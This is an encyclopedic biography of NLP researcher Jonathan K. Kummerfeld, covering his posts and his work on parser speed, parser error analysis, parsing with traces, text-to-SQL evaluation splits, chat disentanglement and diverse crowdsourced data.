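# Jonathan K. Kummerfeld: career and research, from parsing at Berkeley to the University of Sydney

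## Education, posts and professional roles

Jonathan K. Kummerfeld is an Australian computer scientist and a senior lecturer at the University of Sydney. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that analyse or produce human language. Researchers usually class NLP as a branch of artificial intelligence, as the University of Melbourne's *Natural Language Processing* does. In an interview for the University of Sydney's *Academic On Spotlight*, Kummerfeld places it at the intersection of computer science, linguistics and statistics, and says it includes more than ChatGPT.

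Kummerfeld has published since 2008, when he was still an undergraduate. One bibliographic database lists at least 68 of his publications up to 2025. The early ones are largely about how programs can recover the grammatical structure of a sentence, and what goes wrong when they fail. He later studied the data that NLP systems learn from, and then the people who use the systems. His group in Sydney now concentrates on new ways for people to work with AI, including programs that write code on request.

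### Sydney and Berkeley, 2006 to 2016

Kummerfeld studied for a Bachelor of Science (Advanced) (Honours) at the University of Sydney from 2006 to 2009. Australian honours degrees normally end with a year of supervised research, but he started earlier through two university schemes, the Talented Student Program and the Vacation Scholar Program. His research with several faculty members under these schemes led to seven publications, a lot for an undergraduate. His honours adviser was James Curran, an NLP researcher who had also taught him his first programming course. Kummerfeld now describes that course as a data science course from before the term existed.

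He then spent twelve years in the United States. For the first six, from 2010 to 2016, he did a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Dan Klein. He held a 2010 John Monash Scholarship, an award for Australians doing postgraduate study abroad, which supported the doctorate according to the Monash Foundation's *Dr Jonathan Kummerfeld*.

Kummerfeld's doctoral work was on parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence: which words form a phrase, and which phrase belongs to which. This is harder than it looks. In "Anna read the letter from her brother on the train", the phrase "on the train" could describe where Anna was reading or which letter she read, and the parser has to choose. Most parsers of that period learned to make such choices from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked by hand. To test a parser,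 researchers set some of the sentences aside, run the parser on them, and compare its output with the human markings.

The usual score for that comparison is the F-score, which combines two quantities. Precision *P* is the share of the parser's output that is right, and recall *R* is the share of the right answer that the parser found. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

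Suppose the treebank marks ten phrases in a sentence and the parser proposes eight, six of them correct. Precision is then 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and the F-score is about 0.67. The ordinary average is nearly the same here, but it can be much higher than the F-score when a parser proposes only the phrases it is most likely to get right. If the parser proposed a single phrase and it was correct, precision would be 1 and recall 0.1, so the average would be 0.55 but the F-score only 0.18.

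An F-score tells a researcher how much a parser gets wrong and very little about what kind of thing it gets wrong. Much of Kummerfeld's work at Berkeley was error analysis, which means sorting a system's mistakes into types and measuring how much each type costs. He went on publishing with Klein after he left. A journal article by the two of them appeared in 2017, the first journal article in dblp's *Jonathan K. Kummerfeld*, part of a standard bibliography of computer science. (In this field most research comes out at conferences, so a late first journal article is nothing odd.)

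### Michigan and Harvard, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 Kummerfeld moved to the University of Michigan as a postdoctoral researcher in computer science, and his work broadened. A good part of it was now about annotation, the labels that people add to text so that systems can be trained or tested on it. Some annotation, such as the hand-drawn trees of a treebank, is expensive because the annotators need training in linguistics. For simpler labels, researchers often use crowd workers, who are paid for each small task they complete through an online platform. This is faster and cheaper, but it creates problems with quality and fair pay, and Kummerfeld worked on both.

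He also built and examined benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with scoring rules that researchers use to compare systems. For example, a treebank with the F-score is a benchmark for parsers. Two of his benchmark projects at Michigan, both from 2018, dealt with plain-English questions to databases and with chat logs in which several conversations run at once.

His co-authors from these years include two Michigan computer scientists, Rada Mihalcea and Walter Lasecki. Lasecki was one of his collaborators on the chat-log project. Kummerfeld published far more often with Mihalcea. The ACL Anthology, an open archive of NLP papers, has at least nine papers by the two of them from 2020 to 2024 under *Jonathan K. Kummerfeld*, and dblp has another from 2018. Several concern word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Others deal with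 mental health and with empathy in conversation.

Some of the papers with Mihalcea are about language models. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, which also lets it generate text. The chatbots of the 2020s are very large language models, but the idea is much older and is also used for tasks such as suggesting the next word on a phone. In *Leveraging Similar Users for Personalized Language Modeling with Limited Data*, Welch, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried to fit a model to one person's way of writing. Because a new user has written too little to train on, they looked for existing users who write in a similar way and borrowed from them.

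Kummerfeld says in the interview that his Michigan post ended in 2022, while the Monash Foundation gives 2021. Both say he was a visiting scholar at Harvard University in 2021 and 2022, which probably explains the difference. Visiting scholars often keep a position at their home university, so he may have kept his Michigan post during the visit, and the Foundation may have counted only the time before he moved. At Harvard he worked with Elena Glassman, who studies how people interact with computers. Their joint work on tools for reading large amounts of text continued after the visit.

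### Return to Sydney, 2022 to 2026

Kummerfeld returned to the University of Sydney in 2022 as a senior lecturer in the School of Computer Science. He held the post by 5 August, when the Monash Foundation (2022) introduced him with that title. In Australian universities, a senior lecturer ranks between a lecturer and an associate professor, and normally teaches and runs a research programme.

He seems to still hold that rank in late 2026, though the evidence is limited. A Monash Foundation profile listed it as his current role in July 2026. The same profile also listed a post at a peer-review service that he had already left, so it might well miss a recent promotion.

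Kummerfeld's main personal grant in Sydney has been a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a fellowship for work on systems that generate code. It comes from the Australian Research Council, the government body that funds most non-medical research in the country. He argues that people, who now use computers through their hands, eyes and ears, could do more and work faster if they could also speak and have the computer write code in response. For example, he suggests, someone could open a spreadsheet and get a complex chart by describing it.

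The project's formal title is "Generating Plots with Dialogue Based Executable Semantic Parsing", where "plots" are charts. Semantic parsing is related to the parsing he did at Berkeley, but an ordinary parser turns a sentence into a grammatical tree, while a semantic parser turns it into a formal statement of its meaning. "Executable" means that this statement is a program a computer can run. "Dialogue based" means that after the system writes code to draw a chart, the user can ask for changes and the system revises its code instead of starting again. The project also aims to develop ways of training such a system with little input from experts, according to the summary in CivicGraph's *Generating Plots with Dialogue Based Executable Semantic Parsing* (2026), a copy of the grant record. This would continue the Michigan work on cheaper annotation.

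The award is worth up to $473,129. Kummerfeld dates the fellowship 2023 to 2025, which would mean it has ended, but the aggregator CivicGraph gives a closing date of 30 December 2026. CivicGraph is not fully reliable, since it lists the grant as open to applications when Kummerfeld already has it. Its date could still be right, because grants often run past their nominal term and this one may have been extended to the end of 2026.

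In *Recruiting*, a notice to prospective PhD students that was online in March 2026, Kummerfeld explained that every student in his group is funded to do only research for the whole degree, which takes three to four years. The money comes either from one of his grants or from a university fellowship that the student applies for and that covers the entire PhD. He put the standard stipend at about 41,000 Australian dollars a year, tax-free, and said he tries to find each student another 10,000. Parts of the notice may be some years old (it describes visits from overseas researchers as "virtual for now"), so the sums may have changed.

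In the notice, he sought several students for projects combining NLP with crowdsourcing, data science or machine learning. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree with substantial computer science content and some research experience, but not a master's degree or publications. He described himself as "towards the hands-on end as an advisor" and planned weekly group meetings. He told the University of Sydney that his favourite part of the job is the moment in a meeting when he and a student find a new and elegant approach to a problem.

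Much of the group's work involves outside partners. Kummerfeld works on code generation with Tianyi Zhang at Purdue University and Toby Li at the University of Notre Dame, and on clinical notes with Ben Hachey of Sydney's Faculty of Medicine and Health. He also continues to collaborate with Glassman at Harvard. In the same interview he mentioned a new collaboration with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on generating code for scientific research. He was also finishing a project with researchers at the University of Maryland, Princeton and the University of Southern California that used the board game Diplomacy to study how multiple human and artificial agents cooperate. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the project.

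### Peer review, workshops and start-ups

According to the Monash Foundation, Kummerfeld has served on the programme committees of more than 50 conferences and workshops. He is also a standing reviewer for two of the field's main journals, *Computational Linguistics* and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

His largest service role was at ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. Traditionally, each conference ran its own review with its own reviewers. When a rejected paper was sent to the next conference, new reviewers read it from scratch and might object to changes the first reviewers had requested. ARR, which grew out of a 2020 proposal, separates reviewing from the decision to accept a paper. ACL Rolling Review's *A centralized reviewing service for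 ACL conferences* describes the steps. Authors submit a paper to one of the regular cycles and receive several reviews and a meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary and judgement. They may revise the paper and submit it to a later cycle, with the earlier reviews still attached. When they are satisfied, they commit it to a conference, which decides whether to accept it.

The system handles so many papers that its software matters. In a call for more editors, the ACL put the load at close to 10,000 submissions over four two-month cycles. At three reviews per paper, a common number in the field, reviewers would have to write about 7,500 reviews per cycle.

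Kummerfeld was ARR's chief technology officer, for a time jointly with others. The ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) credit him with leading or co-leading two changes for the May 2025 cycle: a new sign-up form for reviewers and a new rule about who must review, which he led with the editors-in-chief Anna Rogers and Michael White. In the February cycle, one nominated author per paper had to complete at least four reviews. From May, every qualified author of a submitted paper had to review. ARR modelled the rule on one at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and introduced it because submissions were rising. Drawing reviewers from the authors means that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. It also obliges people to review who might not have volunteered, and they may review less carefully. The ACL report lists AI-generated reviews, AI-generated papers and fake researcher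 profiles among the problems still open.

The same report called Kummerfeld the "outgoing CTO" and named Sudipta Kar and Freda Shi as co-CTOs. By September 2026, ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Team* listed Shi, Yuntian Deng and Kemal Kurniawan in the role, and Kummerfeld was no longer on the team.

Kummerfeld helped organise the 2025 workshop of the Australasian Language Technology Association, the region's annual NLP meeting. He had published there with colleagues in 2023 and 2024.

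He has also advised start-ups that build products on AI. The Monash Foundation put the number at three in August 2022 and has since updated it to four. One of the start-ups was sold in 2018, while he was at Michigan.

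## Parsing algorithms and the analysis of parser errors

### Faster parsing in Sydney

Around 2010, applications such as question answering needed detailed grammatical analyses of very large amounts of text, and the parsers that produced them were slow. In Sydney, Kummerfeld worked on speeding up one of these parsers, Stephen Clark and James Curran's C&C parser.

The C&C parser uses Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), a theory of grammar that puts most of the information on individual words. Every word gets a category that specifies what it combines with. "Pizza" can be a noun phrase, NP. "Ate" has the category $(S\backslash NP)/NP$, so it takes a noun phrase on its right, then another on its left, to form a sentence, S. Choosing the categories determines much of the parse. For example, "with" has the category $(NP\backslash NP)/NP$ in "I ate pizza with anchovies", which attaches the anchovies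 to the pizza, but a different category in "I ate pizza with cutlery", which attaches the cutlery to the eating.

A supertagger is a program that proposes these categories before parsing begins, based mainly on a few neighbouring words. When limited to one category per word, it was right about 92% of the time, which leaves one or two mistakes in a 20-word sentence, too many for a reliable parse. The C&C supertagger therefore passes on every category whose probability is within a set factor of the most likely one, and the parser picks among them. If the parser finds no complete analysis, the supertagger supplies more categories and the parser starts again, up to a total of five attempts. Extra categories slow the parser because they allow more combinations, and each new attempt takes as long as parsing another sentence.

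A supertagger normally learns the correct categories from a treebank. In *Faster Parsing by Supertagger Adaptation*, Kummerfeld, Roesner and colleagues (2010) ran the existing parser over millions of unannotated sentences and added the categories it used to the supertagger's training data. Some of these categories are wrong, but the parser would have chosen them anyway. If the supertagger proposes the categories the parser would choose and few others, the parser reaches the same analysis with less searching.

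Training on four million extra newspaper sentences increased the parser's speed from 39.6 to 73.3 sentences per second. The F-score, which here measures grammatical relations such as subject and object, barely changed, from 85.46 to 85.42. The supertagger became less accurate by the treebank's standard, falling from 96.3% to 95.2%, which is consistent with the idea that it was learning to predict the parser's choices. Half of the time saved came from 7% of the sentences, which the parser now finished on an earlier attempt and with fewer categories. When the group trained the supertagger on its own output instead, the F-score fell below its starting point, so the useful information came from the parser, which takes the whole sentence into account.

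The group could also use the gain to improve accuracy. When they let the new supertagger propose as many categories as the old one, the F-score on the test set rose from 85.20 to 85.95, while the speed rose only to 42.6 sentences per second. They also adapted the parser to other kinds of text by training on parsed sentences of the same kind, which made it 69% faster on biomedical abstracts and 45% faster on Wikipedia. The paper's introduction gives a speed increase above 50% for all three kinds of text, which the Wikipedia speeds do not support. The adapted versions did slightly worse on newspaper text.

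### Sorting errors by their cause

At Berkeley, Kummerfeld began studying the errors parsers make. By 2012 the best parsers had F-scores above 92% on the standard test, a section of *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank, the main treebank of English. Researchers could examine the remaining errors by counting the wrong phrases, or "brackets", by label, but these counts can mislead because a single mistake can produce several wrong brackets.

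Take the sentence "She said that he left on Tuesday", and suppose that Tuesday is when she said it. The correct tree then attaches "on Tuesday" to "said". A parser attaches it to "left" instead. Each tree has nine labelled brackets:

| Label | Words in the correct tree | Words in the parser's tree | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (sentence or clause) | the whole sentence | the whole sentence | yes |
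| NP (noun phrase) | She | She | yes |
| VP (verb phrase) | said that he left on Tuesday | said that he left on Tuesday | yes |
| SBAR (clause with "that") | that he left | that he left on Tuesday | no |
| S | he left | he left on Tuesday | no |
| NP | he | he | yes |
| VP | left | left on Tuesday | no |
| PP (prepositional phrase) | on Tuesday | on Tuesday | yes |
| NP | Tuesday | Tuesday | yes |

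Six of nine brackets match, so precision, recall and F-score are all 66.7%. The parser's output has three extra brackets and is missing three. These six errors come from one mistake, and moving "on Tuesday" up to "said" fixes them all. A count by label would suggest trouble with clauses and verb phrases instead, because none of the six is a prepositional phrase.

Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, wrote a program that finds such repairs automatically. It lists all the extra and missing brackets, starting with those deepest in the tree, and compares each with templates that the researchers wrote by hand after studying parser output. Each template pairs a pattern of errors with a repair that moves part of the tree, creates a bracket or deletes one. In the example, the extra brackets all end at "Tuesday", the missing ones all end at "left",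 and the two sets overlap. This pattern means that a phrase sits too low in the tree, so the program moves it up and groups together the six errors this fixes.

The program goes through the list repeatedly until no template applies, and each remaining error becomes its own group. Finally, the program classifies each group by what it moved and what was nearby. The type is PP attachment if it moved a prepositional phrase, and coordination if a conjunction such as "and" was right beside the moved part or at its edge.

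This search is greedy, so the program applies a repair as soon as one fits, without checking whether another sequence would be shorter. Finding the shortest sequence took far too long. The researchers tried other search methods on the sentences those methods could handle and got similar results.

They compared thirteen parsers and variants from the previous fifteen years, with F-scores from 85.8% to 92.1%, on 2,416 newspaper sentences. The best was a version of Eugene Charniak's parser with two additions: extra training on its own output, and a reranker, a second model that chooses among the parser's top candidates. It made these errors (four less costly types are left out):

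| Error type | What went wrong | Errors | Wrong brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP attachment | a phrase like "on Tuesday" is in the wrong place | 846 | 1,455 |
| Clause attachment | a whole clause is in the wrong place | 385 | 913 |
| Different label | the words are right but the label is wrong | 377 | 754 |
| Modifier attachment | an adjective or adverb is in the wrong place | 383 | 599 |
| NP attachment | a noun phrase is in the wrong place | 321 | 597 |
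| Coordination | "and" or "or" joins the wrong parts | 209 | 557 |
| Single-word phrase | a bracket around one word is extra or missing | 490 | 490 |
| NP-internal structure | the parts of a noun phrase are wrongly grouped | 299 | 352 |
| Unary | one of two brackets around the same words is extra or missing | 347 | 349 |
| Unclassified | | 655 | 734 |

PP attachment caused a fifth of this parser's wrong brackets. It was the largest named error type for all thirteen parsers, causing between 0.60 and 1.12 wrong brackets per sentence. This confirmed what researchers already believed. Clause attachment, the second largest type, had received much less attention and had improved less than most types. The best parser made only 24% fewer clause attachment errors than Michael Collins's 1997 parser.

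Coordination was the surprise, because researchers had thought it a bigger problem. A coordination error is expensive, at 2.7 wrong brackets on average, but there were few of them. This does not mean that parsers handled "and" well. In the training part of the treebank, prepositional phrases outnumber conjunctions by nearly six to one, while the best parser's PP attachment errors outnumbered its coordination errors by only four to one. By that rough measure, a given "and" was at least as likely to go wrong as a given prepositional phrase. (It is rough because some conjunctions, such as an "And" that opens a sentence, leave the parser nothing to decide.)

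Coordination also became more of a problem outside newspapers. The researchers ran the best parser on eight genres from the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose, and on blogs and emails. Its F-score fell from 92.1% to between 83.6% (humour) and 85.9% on the Brown genres, 84.2% on blogs and 81.2% on emails. Coordination and clause attachment accounted for a disproportionate share of the new errors. On the web texts, the parser also made more errors in noun phrases, largely because its training data contained no web addresses or phone numbers. More suitable training data could fix that, but typing errors and unconventional grammar are harder to handle.

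The same method showed that the better of the parser's two most likely trees for a sentence often had the right PP attachment, but the reranker often failed to choose it. The reranker probably lacked the information needed for that decision. Giving it more candidates hardly helped. The F-score was 91.9% with five candidates and 92.1% with a thousand, although always picking the best of the thousand would have given 98.3%.

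These counts all depend on which repairs the researchers allowed. Different templates would move some errors from one type to another, and a tenth of the best parser's wrong brackets fitted no type. Other researchers can check or change the rules because the code is public as Kummerfeld's *berkeley-parser-analyser*, although he no longer actively develops it.

### Chinese, CCG and coreference

The templates and error types came from English, and the types did not transfer well to Chinese. In *An Empirical Examination of Challenges in Chinese Parsing* (2013), Kummerfeld, Tse and colleagues ran the program on Chinese parser output, and it initially classified over 27% of the errors as "other". They read a hundred sentences and wrote new rules for what they found, which reduced the share to 12% for the Berkeley parser, the best parser they tested.

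The ranking differed greatly from the English one. The internal structure of noun phrases caused 23% of that parser's wrong brackets, coordination 10% and verbs with the wrong arguments 9%. PP attachment caused only 2%, because Chinese normally puts these phrases before the verb, where their attachment is less ambiguous. Part of the difference comes from the treebanks, since the Chinese one marks far more structure inside noun phrases and so gives a parser more chances to make mistakes there.

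Many researchers at the time were trying to improve Chinese parsing through better part-of-speech tags, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. A Chinese word can often be either a noun or a verb. For example, 投资 can mean "invest" or "investment", so a parser may read "firms that Macau invests in" as "Macau investment firms". When Kummerfeld and his co-authors gave the Berkeley parser perfect tags, its F-score rose from 81.1% to 86.8%. But it did not improve on coordination or the choice of verb arguments, so better tagging alone could not solve those problems.

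CCG parsers could not be included in the 2012 comparison because they do not produce Penn Treebank trees. Kummerfeld, Klein and Curran (2012), in *Robust Conversion of CCG Derivations to Phrase Structure Trees*, built a converter from CCG analyses to these trees. In under 100 hours, they wrote instructions for which brackets each of 527 CCG categories should create. The converter works through the CCG analysis from the words upwards, applying the instructions whenever two parts combine. Given correct CCG analyses, it reproduced the treebank's tree exactly for 51.1% of sentences, compared with 39.6% for an earlier method by Clark and Curran.

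On the sentences that convert perfectly, three CCG parsers scored F-scores of 90.9% to 91.7%, and three Penn Treebank parsers scored 89.8% to 94.8%. The CCG parsers were competitive but behind the best. Even this comparison is not quite fair to them, because a parser's incorrect output may be harder to convert than a correct analysis.

Kummerfeld also applied the idea to coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. In a news story, "President Clinton", "Mr. Clinton" and "he" may all belong in one group. In *Error-Driven Analysis of Challenges in Coreference Resolution*, Kummerfeld and Klein (2013) used a program that turns a system's groups into the correct ones in five stages: it corrects the boundaries of expressions, splits groups that mix different things, removes expressions that do not belong, adds missing ones, and merges groups that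 belong together. The program then maps these edits to seven error types. For example, if two groups only need merging, the system has divided one entity between two groups.

They applied this to every system from a 2011 competition and to several others. Kummerfeld's own 2011 entry was near the bottom. Two systems with almost the same scores could make quite different errors, with one making more than twice as many of one type as the other. Better parsers had mostly made fewer errors of every type, but better coreference systems often made fewer of one type and more of another.

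Divided entities were the most frequent error, but whether they lowered scores the most depends on the measure. For ten of the strongest systems, repairing them all would have raised the average F-score by 10.9 points on MUC, a standard measure, and by 4.5 on B³, another. Repairing the entities that systems missed completely would have added 9.3 and 7.0 points. Missed entities were hard to recover because the expressions often have no words in common. Connecting "ImClone stock" with "the share" in the next sentence, for example, requires knowing that a share is a piece of stock.

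### Parsing with traces

Kummerfeld's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Identifying Syntactic Errors and Parsing with Graph Structured Output* (2016), combines the error analysis and the CCG conversion with a new parsing algorithm. The algorithm addresses an omission in most parsers, which left out part of what the Penn Treebank contains. The standard F-score of the time also excluded that part, so it did not reflect the omission.

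The missing part is mainly traces. A trace is a silent marker at the place where a phrase belongs by its meaning but does not appear. In "What did Anna read?", "what" comes first but stands for the thing Anna read, so the treebank has a trace after "read" with a link to "what". A program that answers questions needs such links. A tree cannot hold them, because it attaches each phrase to exactly one place. In "We like running", "we" is the subject of both "like" and "running", so it needs two attachments. The links can also cross each other. A structure that includes them is a graph, which is more general than a tree.

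Searching through all possible graphs for a sentence would take far too long. Kummerfeld and Klein (2017), in *Parsing with Traces*, allow only graphs without loops that also meet a condition called one-endpoint crossing, which Emily Pitler and colleagues had introduced for trees in 2013. Imagine the words in a row, with each link drawn as an arc above them. For any arc, all the arcs that cross it must share an endpoint. Suppose an arc joins words 1 and 4. Arcs from 2 to 5 and from 2 to 6 may both cross it, because they meet at word 2. Arcs from 2 to 5 and from 3 to 6 may not, because they have no word in common. (The algorithm also excludes one rare pattern of interlocking arcs, which never occurs in the treebank under the authors' conventions.)

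The algorithm works by dynamic programming: it finds the best analyses of short stretches of a sentence, stores them, and combines them into longer ones. Each stored piece covers the stretch between two words and may also have links to one word outside it. Because crossing arcs have to meet at a single word, one outside word is enough. The most expensive step joins three neighbouring pieces, which run from word *i* to *k*, from *k* to *l* and from *l* to *j*. It has to consider every choice of these four positions among the *n* words:

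$$\binom{n}{4} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$$

For long sentences, the running time grows as $O(n^4)$, where *n* is the sentence length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by about 16. Standard algorithms for trees take $O(n^3)$ time, so for them the factor is about 8.

The algorithm can build the complete structure of 97.3% of the sentences in the treebank's training portion, while trees without crossing links cover only 43.9%. Much of the gain came from how phrases are represented. One word, the head, stands for each phrase, and with an existing set of rules for choosing heads, coverage was 71.8%. Changing those rules, for example by making the main verb the head of a verb phrase instead of an auxiliary such as "has", raised coverage to 92.4%. Two smaller changes brought it to 97.3%. Just over half of the remaining sentences contain a loop, often because the word "said" interrupts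 a quotation.

Coverage only means that the right structure is among those the algorithm can build. Kummerfeld and Klein's parser, written to test the algorithm, was a proof of concept and was less accurate than the best systems of its day. On ordinary trees it had an F-score of 88.1%, against 90.9% for a 2008 parser that used richer information. It scored 70.6% on traces and the phrases they refer to, against 77.8% for the best earlier system. Of the trace links it proposed, 84% were right, but it found only 60% of those in the treebank. It was also slow, taking 8.6 seconds per sentence, or 0.5 seconds when limited to trees.

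From about 2017, neural networks that score each possible phrase directly surpassed these earlier scores and became the most accurate phrase-structure parsers. Klein was among the researchers who developed them. Work on parsing continues, and Grünewald's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart covers neural dependency parsers, which link words to each other instead of grouping them into phrases, along with the data they need and the uses of their output. But many applications that once needed a parser now use a large language model, which can answer a question about a sentence without producing a tree.

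## Building datasets and checking benchmarks

At Berkeley, Kummerfeld showed that two systems with nearly the same score can make quite different errors. At Michigan, he examined whether benchmarks measured what researchers thought they did.

He later told the University of Sydney that no metric is perfect, so researchers who optimise a system for a metric risk side effects they did not anticipate. One solution he suggests is to test systems with people in careful studies. His dataset work contains plenty of evidence that scores can mislead. It contains less about the side effects of optimising, because most of these studies examine a dataset or a finished system at one point in time and do not follow researchers as they tune a system to a score.

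### Turning questions into database queries

Getting information out of a database normally requires a query in a formal language such as SQL. A text-to-SQL system writes the query from a question in plain English. As with parsers, researchers train the system on some examples, each a question paired with a correct query, and test it on the rest.

Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, found a weakness in how researchers divided the pairs. Suppose the training data include "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and this query, in simplified form:

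```
SELECT instructor FROM classes
WHERE course = "MATH 456" AND semester = "next"
```

The test data might include "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" The usual way of dividing the data, a question split, allows this because the wording is new. But the right answer is a query from the training data with a different course number. A system can memorise that query, swap in "CHEM 789" and answer correctly, even if it cannot write any query it has not seen.

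The researchers proposed a query split instead. They replaced names and numbers with placeholders, grouped questions whose queries were then identical, and put each whole group in either the training data or the test data. A system then has to recombine parts of the queries it was trained on. If the training data includes one query for the courses a professor teaches and another for the courses that meet on Fridays, the system should be able to find that professor's Friday courses.

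To see how far memorising goes, they built a system that can do nothing else. It chooses a query from the training data and fills the gaps with words from the question. They compared it with several neural networks, including one that writes a query piece by piece and can copy words from the question. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each answered correctly (it leaves out two small datasets):

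| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Memorising system, question split | Memorising system, query split | Copying network, question split | Copying network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
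| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

On the question split of Advising, a dataset the group had made, the memorising system beat the network. The network could in principle write new queries, but it rarely did on the query split of Advising, where 675 of its 705 outputs matched another query in the dataset except for the names. Academic is the exception, probably because its questions are simple and all begin with "return me".

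Larger datasets were not necessarily more varied. WikiSQL, the largest at the time, had 80,654 questions, but more than half of its queries followed a single pattern, and no query combined two tables. ATIS had only 5,280 questions but 751 distinct query patterns, compared with 488 in WikiSQL.

The question split is the better test when the data already cover everything users will ask, because it measures whether a system can handle new wordings. Scoring required a query to match the reference answer exactly, so a correct query written differently counted as wrong. The researchers found at least one such case.

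Large language models have since replaced these systems, but the measurement problems remain. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), a survey, describes the query split as the way to test unseen queries within one subject area, and notes that exact matching rejects some correct answers. The common alternative is to run the system's query and the reference query and compare the results, but different queries can return the same result by chance. *SpotIt* (2025) replaced that comparison with a formal check of whether the queries are equivalent. With this check, the reported accuracy of ten leading methods on BIRD, a popular benchmark, dropped by between 11.3% and 14.2%.

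*A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (2026) breaks results down by query type rather than giving only a single score, and includes a test set that matches the mix of queries people write in practice. In *SQLMorph* (2026), Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues automatically make existing test queries more complex because they find public benchmarks too simple to represent company databases.

### Separating conversations in a chat channel

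Researchers who want to train dialogue systems on chat logs first have to separate overlapping conversations, a task known as disentanglement. In 2015, Ryan Lowe and colleagues used a set of rules to extract 930,000 conversations from the help channel for Ubuntu, a free operating system. They had no hand-annotated data to check the results against, but hundreds of papers cited their corpus.

In *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement*, Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues (2018) annotated 77,563 messages, 16 times as many as all earlier public datasets combined. Most came from the Ubuntu channel, at points spread between 2004 and 2018. Five annotators linked each message to the message or messages it answered, and messages connected by these links form one conversation. Annotation took about 240 hours, plus 15 hours to settle disagreements, mainly in the development and test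 sets.

When the group ran Lowe's rules on the test messages, only 10.8% of the extracted conversations were exactly right. The other 89%, the figure given in the published abstract, had missing or extra messages. The main problem was missing messages, which were the only fault in two thirds of the extracted conversations. On average, these lacked 56% of the real conversation. In 47% of cases the first message was not the true start, which is usually the question someone needs answered. One cause was an assumption in the rules that two people rarely answer the same opening message. In the annotated data, 38% of the opening messages that got a reply got more than one.

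The 89% includes conversations that are missing only their end, which does no harm in the corpus's main use, training systems to choose the next message from the beginning of a conversation. With those conversations counted as correct, 80% were faulty, the figure in the 2018 version of the paper. Exact matching is also hard for people, since one disputed link can merge two conversations. Before the annotators settled their disagreements on the test messages, their conversations matched each other with an F-score of only 49.5%. A realistic target is therefore closer to 50% than to 100%, though the rules' score of 8.9% is still very poor. The group's own neural network reached 36.2%.

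The group then used its network to extract a new set of conversations from the full Ubuntu logs, and trained two next-message systems separately on this set and on the faulty corpus. Both systems did worse when the training and test conversations came from different sets, so the choice of data affected what they learned. But the same system did better on both sets, so testing on the faulty corpus still ranked these two systems correctly, even though it was a bad record of how people talk.

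The project soon supplied conversations from the new data for a competition on choosing the next message, in which twenty teams took part. Gunasekara, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2019) describe the competition in *DSTC7 Task 1*. The corpus's main limitation is that it covers almost nothing but technical support. In *Chat Disentanglement*, Gouravajhala, Vernier and colleagues (2023) added data from other subject areas and found that people without linguistic training could annotate accurately. They also found that linking messages was about as accurate as sorting them into groups, whereas earlier work had held that linking was more accurate.

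### Making crowd workers vary their wording

A digital assistant has to recognise the type of each request it receives, such as a question about a bank balance. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset with 150 request types from ten areas of life, along with out-of-scope queries that fit none of the types. Earlier datasets had a correct type for every request, so they could not be used to test whether a system recognises requests it cannot handle. The classifiers tested in the paper did well on the 150 types but poorly at identifying out-of-scope queries.

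Much of the data for assistants comes from crowd workers who paraphrase a given request, and they tend to stay close to the original. Kummerfeld recalls that the solution, to forbid certain words, came up in a meeting with a student. Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, turned it into a loop:

1. Workers paraphrase requests without restrictions.
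2. The researchers train a simple classifier to predict the type of request from its individual words.
3. For each type, they ban the words that the classifier relies on most, ignoring rare ones.
4. Workers paraphrase again without the banned words, and the researchers return to step 2.

The banned words are the ones a system could use as a shortcut. For "What is the capital of Florida?", workers with no restrictions wrote sentences like "what is florida's capital". Without "florida", they wrote "the sunshine state", and without "capital", they wrote "seat of government". Banning "what" changed the sentence's structure, as in "tell me the name of florida's capital".

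The group used the loop to write harder test sets for five existing datasets. They then tested BERT, a language model from Google that was standard at the time, after training it on each dataset's original training data. The table shows its accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | No banned words | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 88.2 | 55.0 | 56.7 | 51.0 |
| Snips | 96.9 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
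| The 150-type dataset | 93.7 | 80.4 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Facebook | 77.4 | 72.6 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| Liu | 93.4 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 76.5 |

With two banned words, the median drop was 9 points and the largest was 33.2, on ATIS. The drop on the group's own dataset from the year before was 13.3 points.

Some of the new requests used odd wording that a system hardly needs to understand. For example, one worker who was not allowed to write "tires" asked when the car needed new "shoes". The researchers checked every paraphrase for meaning and considered such cases rare, though they became more common as the list of banned words grew. Odd wording is unlikely to explain the whole drop in performance on ATIS and the 150-type dataset, because most of it came with the first two banned words.

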